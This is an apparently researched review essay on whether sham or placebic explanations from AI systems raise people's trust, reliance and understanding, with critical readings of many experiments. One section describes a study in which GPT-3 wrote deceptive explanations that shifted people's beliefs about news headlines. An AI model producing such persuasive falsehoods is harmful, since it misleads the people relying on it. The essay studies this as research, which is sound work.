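A meaningless explanation can be easier to spot in a picture than in a stock sentence. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photos of cats and dogs, each with the answer of a supposed image classifier. One third saw no explanation. Another third saw red boxes over features people use to tell the animals apart, such as ears, eyes and snouts. The rest saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand, tested them beforehand on 14 people, and dropped or revised any that too few people rated as intended.

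The system's answers were right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Afterwards the students predicted whether the system would be right about each of 50 new photos and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Nourani and colleagues treat these measures as related to trust, but they did not ask the students about trust directly.

Students who had seen the meaningless boxes expected the system to fail more often than those who had seen meaningful boxes (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001), even though all three groups had watched it make the same number of mistakes. They also gave significantly lower percentage estimates of its accuracy than students who had seen no boxes. Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not perceive the system as significantly more accurate than those who had seen none.

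The students who saw meaningless boxes may have been right to give lower accuracy estimates. If a classifier recognises dogs by the grass behind them, its accuracy on 40 photos is a poor guide to its accuracy on photos taken indoors. Nourani and colleagues call the students' figures underestimates because they are lower than the accuracy the students had observed, but that comparison is fair only if the new photos are no harder for the system. The students also had to rate how well the boxes explained the answer after every photo. Ordinary users would think much less about a strange heatmap, so it may affect them less.

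The experiment involved no model, so neither set of boxes was more faithful than the other. The students reacted to whether the boxes made sense to them.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, each used with no explanation, a faithful one or an unfaithful one. Explanations did not raise stated trust in any of the three. With the best classifier, adding an explanation lowered trust. With the 76% classifier, the unfaithful explanation lowered trust and the faithful one left it unchanged. With the worst classifier, neither kind of explanation changed trust, which the researchers take to mean that explanations don't fool people into trusting a bad classifier.

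### Plausible reasons for random answers

People can dismiss a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time only if they can see that it is wrong. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) used questions on which people couldn't see this. The 162 participants judged from a few measurements whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. A random classifier called SAL3 gave its own answer to each question, and the researchers selected cases in which half of its answers were right.

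One group saw only the answers. The other also saw explanations, for example that SAL3 predicted a low risk of stroke because 86% of people with similar values were at low risk. The figures came from real records, but SAL3 had not used them. The software searched the records for similar cases and reported whatever supported the random answer. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases matched the random answer, the software instead explained which values would have to be different for the answer to change.

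These explanations raised the trust people reported. The odds of a higher rating for "I trust the system" were 2.7 times as high with explanations as without (95% interval 1.4 to 5.3). The odds of a higher rating for trusting SAL3 to do the rest of the work alone were twice as high (1.05 to 3.7).

This is an effect of showing a sham explanation rather than none, and the sham was far from empty. A reader may reasonably take the 86% as evidence about the patient, without knowing that the software chose it to fit the answer, which makes the text close to a persuasive falsehood. It could not be compared with a real explanation because the classifier's answers were random.

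### Reasons from people and reasons from machines

*In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) tested whether the source of a decision matters. In an online experiment, 491 people used a website that supposedly used AI to detect fake news or assess someone's personality. The website gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Some participants were told that the AI followed rules made by humans, and others that it had learned its rules from data.

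The experiment compared AI that used human-made rules with AI that used machine-learned rules. Explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust overall, but by different mechanisms for the two types. Shymanski and colleagues summarise the study as showing that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when it came from a machine. Everyone in the experiment dealt with an AI, though, so "human" here refers to an AI whose rules were made by humans. People also had less of a sense of dealing with someone when the AI's rules were machine-learned, which made them less certain and less trusting.

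Lee and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI moderators who remove online comments. Shymanski and colleagues report that a placebic explanation in that study made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Perceived bias is not the same as trust, but the pattern matches the one Liu found.

This may be because people give a human the benefit of the doubt. An empty reason from a person suggests that they have a proper one, or at least shows some courtesy, while "The algorithm calculated it" does neither.

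*Rejected by an AI?* gives some evidence against the alternative, that people pay less attention to explanations from machines. More than 900 people rated the fairness of a job rejection that came from an AI or a human, with or without an explanation. The explanation raised the average rating of the outcome's fairness from 1.86 to 2.18 when the rejection came from an AI, but only from 2.18 to 2.23 when it came from a human. If both patterns hold, people do pay attention to a machine's reasons but want them to have some content. However, the study measured perceived fairness, not trust, and had no sham explanation.

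A vague explanation can reduce trust whether it comes from a human or an algorithm. In *Common sense or censorship*, 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal judged the removal of online posts by human or algorithmic moderators. Some got no reason, some a link to the community guidelines and some a specific explanation. Sending people to the guidelines lowered their trust and made the outcome seem less fair. Such a link resembles a placebic explanation because it implies that the post broke a rule but leaves the reader to work out which one. People may also have resented having to look for the rule themselves.

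### What could explain the differences

The results line up as follows:

| Study | People | Sham | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | 30 | Empty reasons, plus a promise of the best result | More trust (not tested for significance) |
| Ooge and colleagues | 37 | Empty reason | No significant difference |
| Liu | 491 | Placebic explanation | More trust with human-made rules, not with machine-learned ones |
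| Sadeghi and colleagues | 162 | Plausible statistics for random answers | More trust |
| Nourani and colleagues | 60 | Boxes on irrelevant parts of a photo | Lower perceived accuracy |

None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the rest the same, so it remains untested whether empty explanations work better when little is at stake. Langer's photocopier experiment suggests that they do, and Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk app for that reason. Little was at stake on the maths website either, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a pupil's time, yet the placebo did not raise stated trust there. Sadeghi's topics, strokes and drinking water, sound more serious, but participants lost nothing by trusting SAL3. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing high-risk decisions, such as those in medicine.

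People's trust in an empty explanation may depend on whether they can see that it doesn't match the system's answer, which fits the heatmap results well. People can easily tell that a box around grass has nothing to do with a dog, but few can check a claim about people with similar glucose levels. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that when people can't judge a system's answers, they base their trust on whatever else is available, including explanations.

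Their own experiment does not test this, because all its questions were hard. Their closest check was whether explanations had more influence on people who were less sure of their first answer. These people switched to SAL3's answer much more often than those who were surer, but explanations did not have a significantly larger effect on them.

Better evidence comes from *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. In two experiments, participants rated explanations of a system's wrong answers as much less helpful in a familiar domain than in an unfamiliar one. People who know a subject can evidently recognize a bad explanation, at least when the answer it supports is wrong.

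However, the difference between the meal app and the maths website can't be explained by how easy the emptiness was to spot, because both placebic texts gave plainly empty reasons. Most of the pupils using the maths website noticed this, but eight of ten meal app users said the scope and content of its explanations were just right.

Liu's and Lee's results predict that an empty reason from an algorithm will have no effect on trust. This matches the maths website but not the meal app, where trust rose even though the reason also came from an algorithm.

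The two sham explanations that raised trust in a machine's own answers both gave people a reason to expect good answers. Users of the meal app were promised the best result, and users of SAL3 were shown a percentage. Wiski's placebo only stated where the recommendation had come from. Reassurance, true or not, may therefore add trust, while a bare "because" from a machine adds little. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and with so few studies, several others would fit as well.

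### What newer studies leave out

Studies from 2025 and 2026 do little to answer this question, because each lacks something the comparison needs. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used software that searches for the best settings of a process and received explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language. All three formats raised reported trust compared with no explanation, with no significant difference between them.

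Ratings of reliability and general trust in automation rose, but ratings of how well people understood and could predict the system did not. People may have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, or the content may have convinced them that the system was competent without showing them how it worked. Including a group that received a sham explanation could have distinguished between these possibilities.

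The same gap exists for explanations written by language models, which are much more fluent than those in the meal app. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people how much they trusted an AI system's outputs on a seven-point scale. Participants saw the answer alone or with the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. None of these conditions included a sham explanation, although shuffled reasoning would have been easy to add.

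Two other recent experiments, by Shymanski and colleagues on pensions and by Lukassen and colleagues on electricity forecasts, included sham explanations but did not measure trust.

The guess about promises would be easy to test. The meal app's sentence about lunch combines a promise (the recommendation gives the best result) with an empty reason (the algorithm calculated it). Researchers could show one group neither part, one only the promise, one only the reason and one both. With 32 people per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation for either part. They would need about 126 per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the reason's effect with the promise and its effect without it.

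## Do sham explanations change whether people follow the AI?

Two of the small trust studies also recorded behaviour, and in both, people given an empty explanation followed the recommendation more. Users of the meal app chose the salad more often, and pupils on the maths website accepted more exercises. Larger experiments have had mixed results. Randomly placed highlights made people follow an AI more, plausible but invented text had no measurable effect, and visibly inaccurate explanations made people follow it less.

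### Random highlights on hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid writers. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews in a one-step procedure and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

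One group saw only the classifier's answer. Another also saw a heatmap of the ten words with the most weight in the classifier, where darker blue meant more weight. The colours did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake". For the sham explanation, Lai and Tan highlighted the same number of words at random.

Workers followed the classifier in 73.4% of decisions with random highlights and in 78.7% with real ones. Both rates were significantly higher than with the classifier's answer alone. An upper limit for that last rate follows from how often the workers were right:

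accuracy = 0.87 × (share of right answers followed) + 0.13 × (1 − share of wrong answers followed)

Workers who saw only the classifier's answer had an accuracy of 61.9%. If they had followed right and wrong answers equally often, both shares would have been 66%. In fact they followed right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, as workers did in every condition, so their overall rate must have been below 66%. The same reasoning gives a lower limit for accuracy with random highlights:

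| | Answer only | Random highlights | Real highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the classifier | below 66% | 73.4% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy | 61.9% | above 67% | 72.5% |

The presence effect on following the classifier is therefore at least 7 percentage points, and the content effect is 5. More than half of the increase came from highlights unrelated to the classifier's reasons.

Lai and Tan conclude from the remaining 5 points that people can get value from real highlights "beyond the placebo effect". The difference is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. That value is consistent with treating the 1,600 decisions in each condition as independent. If each person's decisions correlated at 0.2, as in the earlier example, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The difference may also exist only because the random highlights looked broken.

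### More accurate, but no more selective

Random highlights raised participants' accuracy by at least 5 points because they led participants to follow a classifier that was much better at the task.

The published rates imply that workers shown real highlights followed about 79% of the classifier's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. This gap was not significant, but the gap with random highlights was (p = 0.015), so there is no sign that real highlights made people better at spotting the classifier's mistakes. The estimates for wrong answers are rough because the classifier was wrong in only about 200 of the 1,600 decisions per condition.

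Lai and Tan also tested the effect of stating the classifier's accuracy. Telling workers that it was about 87% accurate raised their own accuracy to 74.6%, slightly more than the real highlights did. Other groups were told it was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even the workers told 50%, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers, followed the classifier significantly more than workers given no figure.

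When Lai and Tan explained that 50% accuracy meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", workers followed the classifier about 10% less than when they saw only the percentage, and no longer significantly more than when they saw no accuracy figure. Many people had apparently taken any accuracy figure as a good sign until the wording made clear how poor this one was.

### Invented reasons for Eurovision predictions

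Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found no such increase. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each song before answering. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers.

The study's software, not an AI, chose the predictions so that half were right and many contradicted the participant. One group of 40 participants saw each prediction with what the researchers call a *bogus explanation*, one that sounds plausible but has no connection to how the prediction was made. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it write the reasons. One explanation praised the determination in a line of an Austrian song and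 predicted that the song would win.

Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 given none. This difference is well within chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 percentage points fewer people switching to 10 points more, though Spillner and colleagues describe it in their abstract as fewer people following the AI. On average, people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

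The groups also differed before the AI was involved. Those who later saw bogus explanations had got 70% of the songs right on their own, compared with 63% in the other group, and had taken longer to choose, which may have made them less willing to switch.

People switched to the AI's answer in 11% of the cases where that was the right decision, with or without explanations. When it was the wrong decision, they switched in 7% of cases with explanations and 9% without. But these percentages come from about 15 switches per group, far too few to tell whether the explanations affected people's judgment. There was also little room for a decrease, since hardly anyone followed the AI even without explanations. Ignoring it was sensible because most people were better at the task than the AI.

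There were few switches, but there is little sign that participants saw through the explanations. Only two of the 23 who commented on plausibility called the explanations implausible, and one other person noticed that they contradicted each other. Nobody pointed out that some texts mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, although participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Participants with bogus explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI (a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55), though only 31 people filled in that questionnaire.

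The study had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't measure the effect of an explanation's content. Spillner and colleagues planned to make that comparison next.

### "Because it looks like a trophy"

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions in different people. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by showing about 225 people 60 blurred photos of everyday objects each. A simulated classifier named the object in each photo and was right about 48 of the 60. For a photo of a trophy, for instance, one group read only "This is a trophy." The placebic group also read "because it looks like a trophy", and the third group read that the object had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base.

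These real explanations came from people, because there was no model whose reasoning they could describe. In a preliminary study, 60 participants had named the blurred objects and described the features they used to identify them. The second most common guess for each object served as the wrong label, with a matching reason. For example, the trophy was labeled a medal, with the explanation that it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon.

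Participants rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 7. Pias and colleagues report how the effect of explanations varied with people's traits, rather than an average effect for everyone. People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more when there was no explanation, and so did people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. The next table gives the change in an explanation's effect on agreement, relative to no explanation, for each additional point on the trait:

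| Trait | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with technology | +0.21 | +0.27 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.13 |

All four estimates were significant, and within each row they are almost the same. People therefore seem to differ in how they respond to having an explanation at all, whatever it contains. The explanation "because it looks like a trophy" has no detail, although the paper's subtitle attributes the lower agreement to detailed explanations.

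Pias and colleagues recommend not giving explanations to people with high neuroticism and little comfort with technology. That makes sense only if the goal is agreement. A fifth of the labels were wrong, and the analysis does not separate them from the correct ones. It therefore cannot show whether the explanations helped anxious participants by making them more suspicious of wrong labels or did harm by leading them to reject correct ones. The ratings also had no consequences, since everyone received the same seven dollars.

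### Flaws that people can see

Inaccurate explanations clearly reduced agreement in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study in which people reviewed a system's answers to questions about videos. The answers were equally accurate in every condition, but people agreed with them most when the explanations were accurate, less when there were no explanations, and least when the explanations were inaccurate. They also rated the inaccurate explanations as less helpful. This matches the study that used photos of cats and dogs, where boxes around the background made students expect more mistakes.

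As with those photos, people's doubts may have been justified, but overall agreement doesn't show whether people given inaccurate explanations rejected wrong answers in particular or more answers in general.

Even readers who know little about a subject can notice when a written reason doesn't support its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied such reasons in an experiment with 589 people, reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024) and published in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Participants rated how true 20 news headlines were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. About half the participants also saw reasons for the verdict, written by GPT-3,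 a language model already outdated when the results appeared.

A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding GPT-3's reasons increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. Because these reasons were persuasive falsehoods, we can't attribute the extra effect to the mere presence of an explanation.

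Danry and colleagues then compared reasons that, if true, would prove the verdict with reasons that would not. For example, one GPT-3 text supported a headline about the American news channel Newsmax planning to expand on the grounds that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.

People believed false headlines less when the reason did not support the verdict (effect −0.35, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues take this as evidence that logical skills protect people from deception. For true headlines, which the AI wrongly called false, the effect was not significant (−0.31, p = 0.13), and its direction fits poorly with this interpretation. A weak argument against a true headline should leave people believing it more, but the estimate points to less belief.

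The choice of headlines could account for both numbers. Each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, so the researchers never compared a valid and an invalid reason for the same headline. The headlines with invalid reasons may have been less believable. A parallel set of trivia questions also raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked their material. They classed "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the correct explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

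Readers can also notice contradictions without expert knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

### A sign of competence, or evidence against the AI

People can respond to shams in opposite ways without being irrational. Imagine a user who thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). She therefore expects it to be right 70% of the time. She also assumes that a good AI's explanations look sensible in 90% of cases and a poor AI's in 60%. A single explanation then changes her estimate as follows:

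| She sees | Chance that the AI is good | Chance that its answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 70% |
| A sensible-looking explanation | 60% | 74% |
| An odd-looking explanation | 20% | 58% |

If she is 72% sure of her own answer, a sensible-looking explanation is enough to make her switch to the AI's. If she is 65% sure, she would follow the AI if it gave no explanation, but not if it gave an odd one. The odd explanation has the larger effect because she expects most explanations to look sensible.

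Whether a sham explanation looks sensible depends on what the user can check. Users could mistake randomly highlighted words in a hotel review for patterns that a good classifier had found, but anyone can see when a system points to the wrong part of a video.

If the user makes a mistake, it is assuming that a poor AI would have more trouble producing a sensible explanation. ChatGPT wrote reasonable-sounding explanations for Eurovision predictions that no model had made. If good and poor AIs give equally sensible explanations, a sensible explanation doesn't help her tell which one she is using, and she should stay at 70%.

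This account fits the hotel and video studies, but it also predicts that the bogus Eurovision texts should have made people switch more often, which they did not detectably do. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the account is right. Lai and Tan's workers saw the advice at once, were no better than chance on their own and got their advice from a good classifier. Spillner's participants had already committed to an answer, were right about two thirds of the time and had an AI that was right half the time. Each of these differences could have made Spillner's participants less willing to switch. A better test would show the same people random highlights on both easy and hard texts.

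### Explanations by newer language models

Recent experiments with language models tend to report right and wrong answers separately, which makes them more informative about reliance than most of the older work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged whether a model's solutions to eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Four were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people per condition:

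| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The researchers conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was as large as with the two-sided arguments. It is also unclear whether either kind of explanation helped, because a gap of 21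 points differs from one of 6 by only about one and a half standard errors, even if all decisions are treated as independent.

The one-sided argument comes closest to a sham. A different model wrote it afterwards to justify the answer, so it could not describe how the first model had reached that answer. Yet in 83% of cases participants said that it helped them understand how the AI had got to its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning that the first model had produced. Unlike random highlights, however, the argument contained physics and mathematics, which people could use to judge the answer.

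*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much clearer benefit on LSAT questions. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions and found the right answer 47.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, the highest rates among the four kinds of support tested. Overall, they were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction and 60% for the AI alone.

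An empty text might have raised the first of these rates by making people more trusting, or the second by making them more suspicious. It is unlikely to have raised both unless it made people think harder about the questions. The study had no sham condition to rule that out, but another group read explanations by experts and was right only 55.5% of the time. Both groups read explanations, so the mere presence of one can't account for the 17-point difference between them. The language model's texts may have contained better arguments or just been easier to follow.

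## Do real explanations beat sham ones at improving understanding and decisions?

Real explanations have beaten sham ones in a few experiments, mostly where they taught people a rule that also applied to later cases. Examples include which part of a photo a classifier relies on and when to start drawing a pension. There is much less evidence that real explanations help people judge a single piece of advice better than sham ones do.

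Trust ratings and counts of how often people follow an AI don't measure learning, so most of the experiments in this section removed the explanations and then tested people on new cases.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict what a model will do. Someone who has seen many heatmaps from the restaurant AI may learn that it gives "wonderful" a lot of weight. She can then predict that it will call "Wonderful menu, raw chicken" positive, although she would call it negative herself. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's answer to a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, they predict how its answer would change if the case were different, for instance if the reviewer had written "adequate" instead of "wonderful".

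Colin and colleagues used forward simulation in their three image tasks. Participants went through three rounds, each with five study images and seven new test images. The study images came with the classifier's answers and, in most conditions, heatmaps, but the test images came with neither. The researchers compared six heatmap methods against no explanation and against their sham, the heatmap of what catches the eye. In the two animal tasks, they chose images so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so someone who simply named the right animal would score 50%.

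The next table averages the published accuracies over the three rounds:

| Correct predictions | None | Sham | Average of six real methods | Best real method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 72.3% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Two species of fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 60.0% |

The average over all six methods is the fairer comparison, because the best of six will look good partly by luck. On average, real heatmaps beat the sham by 14 percentage points for huskies and wolves and by 6 for leaves, and all six methods beat it in both tasks. For foxes, the average difference was under 1 point, with three methods above the sham and three below.

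Colin and colleagues tested for significance only against the group without explanations. Three methods did significantly better than that group for huskies and wolves, three for leaves and none for foxes. Their figures still allow a rough comparison with the sham. For leaves, the method Integrated Gradients beat no explanation by 8.3 points (p = 0.03), and SmoothGrad beat the sham by the same amount. Since every condition had a group of about 30, SmoothGrad's lead would probably have been significant too. For huskies and wolves, the best method's lead over the sham was almost three times as large.

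The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from the roughly 720 who passed the checks. One check came after people had started to see heatmaps, so it may have removed different kinds of people from different conditions.

In the husky task, heatmaps help expose a bias. The classifier judged by the background, which is easy to work out when the heatmaps repeatedly highlight the snow. Fel (2024), one of Colin's co-authors, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps are good enough for spotting biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

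Even where real heatmaps helped, the best method depended on the task. Saliency, the simplest of the six methods, was the weakest for huskies and wolves but almost the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its fine-grained heatmaps suit small features such as leaf veins but become noisy when the classifier uses a large area such as the background.

Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to score each heatmap method for faithfulness and found no clear link between that score and how well people predicted the model's output. If anything, the more faithful methods helped slightly less. An accurate explanation can still do no better than a sham if people can't see the model's rule in it.

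### Why the foxes were harder

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier uses but not what about that part matters. Highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to a pointed ear or a round one. To test this, they used software to measure how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. The parts were generally more alike for the foxes than for the huskies and wolves or the leaves.

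Similarity can't be the whole explanation. Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions about leaves, even though the leaf regions it highlighted looked as much alike as the fox regions did.

*CRAFT* (2022) introduced a method designed to show the missing "what". It presents groups of similar image patches that stand for something the network has detected, along with maps of where these appear in each picture. In the same three tasks, people who saw these explanations correctly predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers about huskies and wolves and 86.1% about leaves, but only 52.2% about foxes, which was less than with the sham heatmap. Either the method failed to find the features the classifier was using, or the missing "what" wasn't the main problem.

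The accuracies for no explanation and for the sham are the same in both papers, so the later researchers evidently compared their new participants with the groups from the earlier experiment. This means participants were not randomly assigned between the new and earlier groups. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the 12-point gain over the best heatmap for huskies and wolves, though probably not all of it.

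Newer simulatability studies don't always include a sham. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 people predicted an AI's decisions after training with one of two kinds of explanation or none. The researchers tested everyone both with and without the explanations on screen, which helps separate what people had learned from what they could read off the display. But they had no sham condition, so they can't rule out that people with explanations paid more attention during training.

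### Teaching chess tactics

In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, 108 online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with the tutor and then attempted up to five test puzzles without it. The score rewards speed as well as accuracy. A perfect two-move solution earns 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48.

| Average score | None | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
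| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

On the test, the group with real explanations scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024) but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. During practice, the placebic group significantly outscored the group without explanations (also p = 0.024). Shymanski and colleagues think the empty sentences gave people confidence in the tutor and in themselves but no knowledge they could use later. Alternatively, a sentence calling the recommended move the best one may have led people to play it sooner, which would raise practice scores without changing how well they understood chess.

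The test result covers 208 of 371 attempts, by 70 people. Shymanski and colleagues discarded attempts that people did not finish, that took over five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes. This removed about 44% of the attempts in every group, so it did not obviously favour one of them. But an unfinished puzzle is a failure, and excluding failures means the study compares only how well people solved the puzzles they finished. It can't show whether real explanations helped people to solve more puzzles.

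Each person contributed about three attempts, and the researchers also don't mention adjusting for this. If they treated the attempts as independent, the p-values are too low.

### Teaching when to claim a pension

The pension study by Shymanski and colleagues is stronger, with 189 people in three equal groups and no such filter. Participants worked through ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios. After each practice scenario, everyone saw the best ages to file and how far off they had been, so even the group without explanations could work out the rules. The other two groups also read explanations, which were placebic for one group and real for the other.

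| Average error in years | None | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read real explanations made errors 0.53 years smaller than people who had read placebo explanations (p = 0.0025). Their errors were also 0.35 years smaller than those of the group without explanations, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.073). They earned significantly higher bonuses than both other groups (p = 0.036 compared with no explanation).

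Real explanations beat placebic ones on both errors and bonuses, but the evidence that they beat no explanation is borderline because the two measures gave different results. They differed because a choice that was off by eight years added more error than one that was off by four, but neither earned a bonus.

Most of the gap between the real and placebic groups was already there during practice, when it was 0.41 years. People may have picked up the rules within the first few scenarios. The group with real explanations may also have been slightly better from the start. A short test before the first explanation would have shown whether it was.

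In both studies, the placebic group did slightly worse on the test than the group without explanations. These differences were not significant, but they made the content effect larger than the total effect. If the researchers had used only a placebic control, they would have reported a clear benefit of explanations in both studies. A company deciding whether to add explanations to its product needs the comparison with no explanations, which leaves the benefit uncertain.

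The researchers wrote all the explanations in both studies themselves. They based the pension texts on a public calculator, and the real ones state the rule that participants then needed for the test, so it is unsurprising that they helped. The studies show that a good explanation written by a person works better than an empty one, but they can't show that software for explaining AI models produces such explanations. Colin's husky and leaf tasks are better evidence on that point because their heatmaps came from real methods applied to real classifiers.

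### Satisfaction did not follow learning

The pension study, like Shymanski and colleagues' chess study, showed no placebo effect on satisfaction. People with placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people without explanations (p = 0.61).

The pension study gives some support to another of their predictions, that placebic explanations satisfy people as much as real ones. The two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). Only one of the three statements behind this rating was about the agent's explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the agent or working with it. People may therefore have liked the agent equally but thought differently of its explanations.

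The chess study adds little evidence here. Its groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation is irrelevant to how satisfied people are with it. But only 29 to 35 people answered in each group, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

In the pension study, people who made smaller errors on the test were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction). They had seen their errors before they filled in the questionnaire, so they may have been rating their own success. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to performance (−0.07), so a researcher who measured only that would have missed the half-year difference in errors.

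### Shuffled texts for artificial readers

Lukassen and colleagues ran the closest test of whether an explanation has to be about the case at hand, but their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are not evidence about people. The same models also wrote the explanations, and both were outdated by the time the results appeared in May 2026.

The models were given each electricity forecast with its inputs, SHAP scores and general accuracy figures. They had to classify the forecast's error as under 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30% or over 30%.

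| | No text | Shuffled text | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

The three accuracies do not differ significantly. But the correct category was "5 to 15%" for 29 of the 60 weeks, so always giving that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the models were in any condition. The task may have been impossible, because a text about why the forecast was high gives little information about how much electricity the household went on to use. If no explanation could have helped, we can't use the lack of a content effect to judge explanations in tasks where they could help.

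Lukassen and colleagues describe this task as forward simulation, although the readers could already see the forecast and were judging its error. In a separate test of counterfactual simulation, the models predicted whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the inputs. They were right 53.3% of the time without a text and 57.9% with a real one, but the difference was not significant. This test did not include shuffled texts.

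The total effect of real texts on the confidence ratings was significant (p = 0.002), but neither the presence effect nor the content effect was. The ratings therefore don't show whether the mere presence of a text makes the models more confident.

Another of the team's experiments casts further doubt on that total effect. It also compared real texts with no text, using the same task, weeks and models. The rise in confidence, from 3.81 to 3.92, was not significant (p = 0.62), though the correction for multiple comparisons was stricter this time. Accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.2%.

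The models were right 39.2% of the time with real texts in one experiment and 47.9% in the other. This gap of almost 9 points between two runs of apparently the same condition is four times the difference between real and shuffled texts. Showing whether the content affects even language models' forecasts would require many more forecasts and a task on which the models can beat a fixed guess.

### Advice on a single case

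Apart from the two studies by Shymanski and colleagues, hardly any human studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have compared the effects of real and sham explanations on understanding or decisions. Experiments on AI advice usually compare advice with and without an explanation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, for example, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

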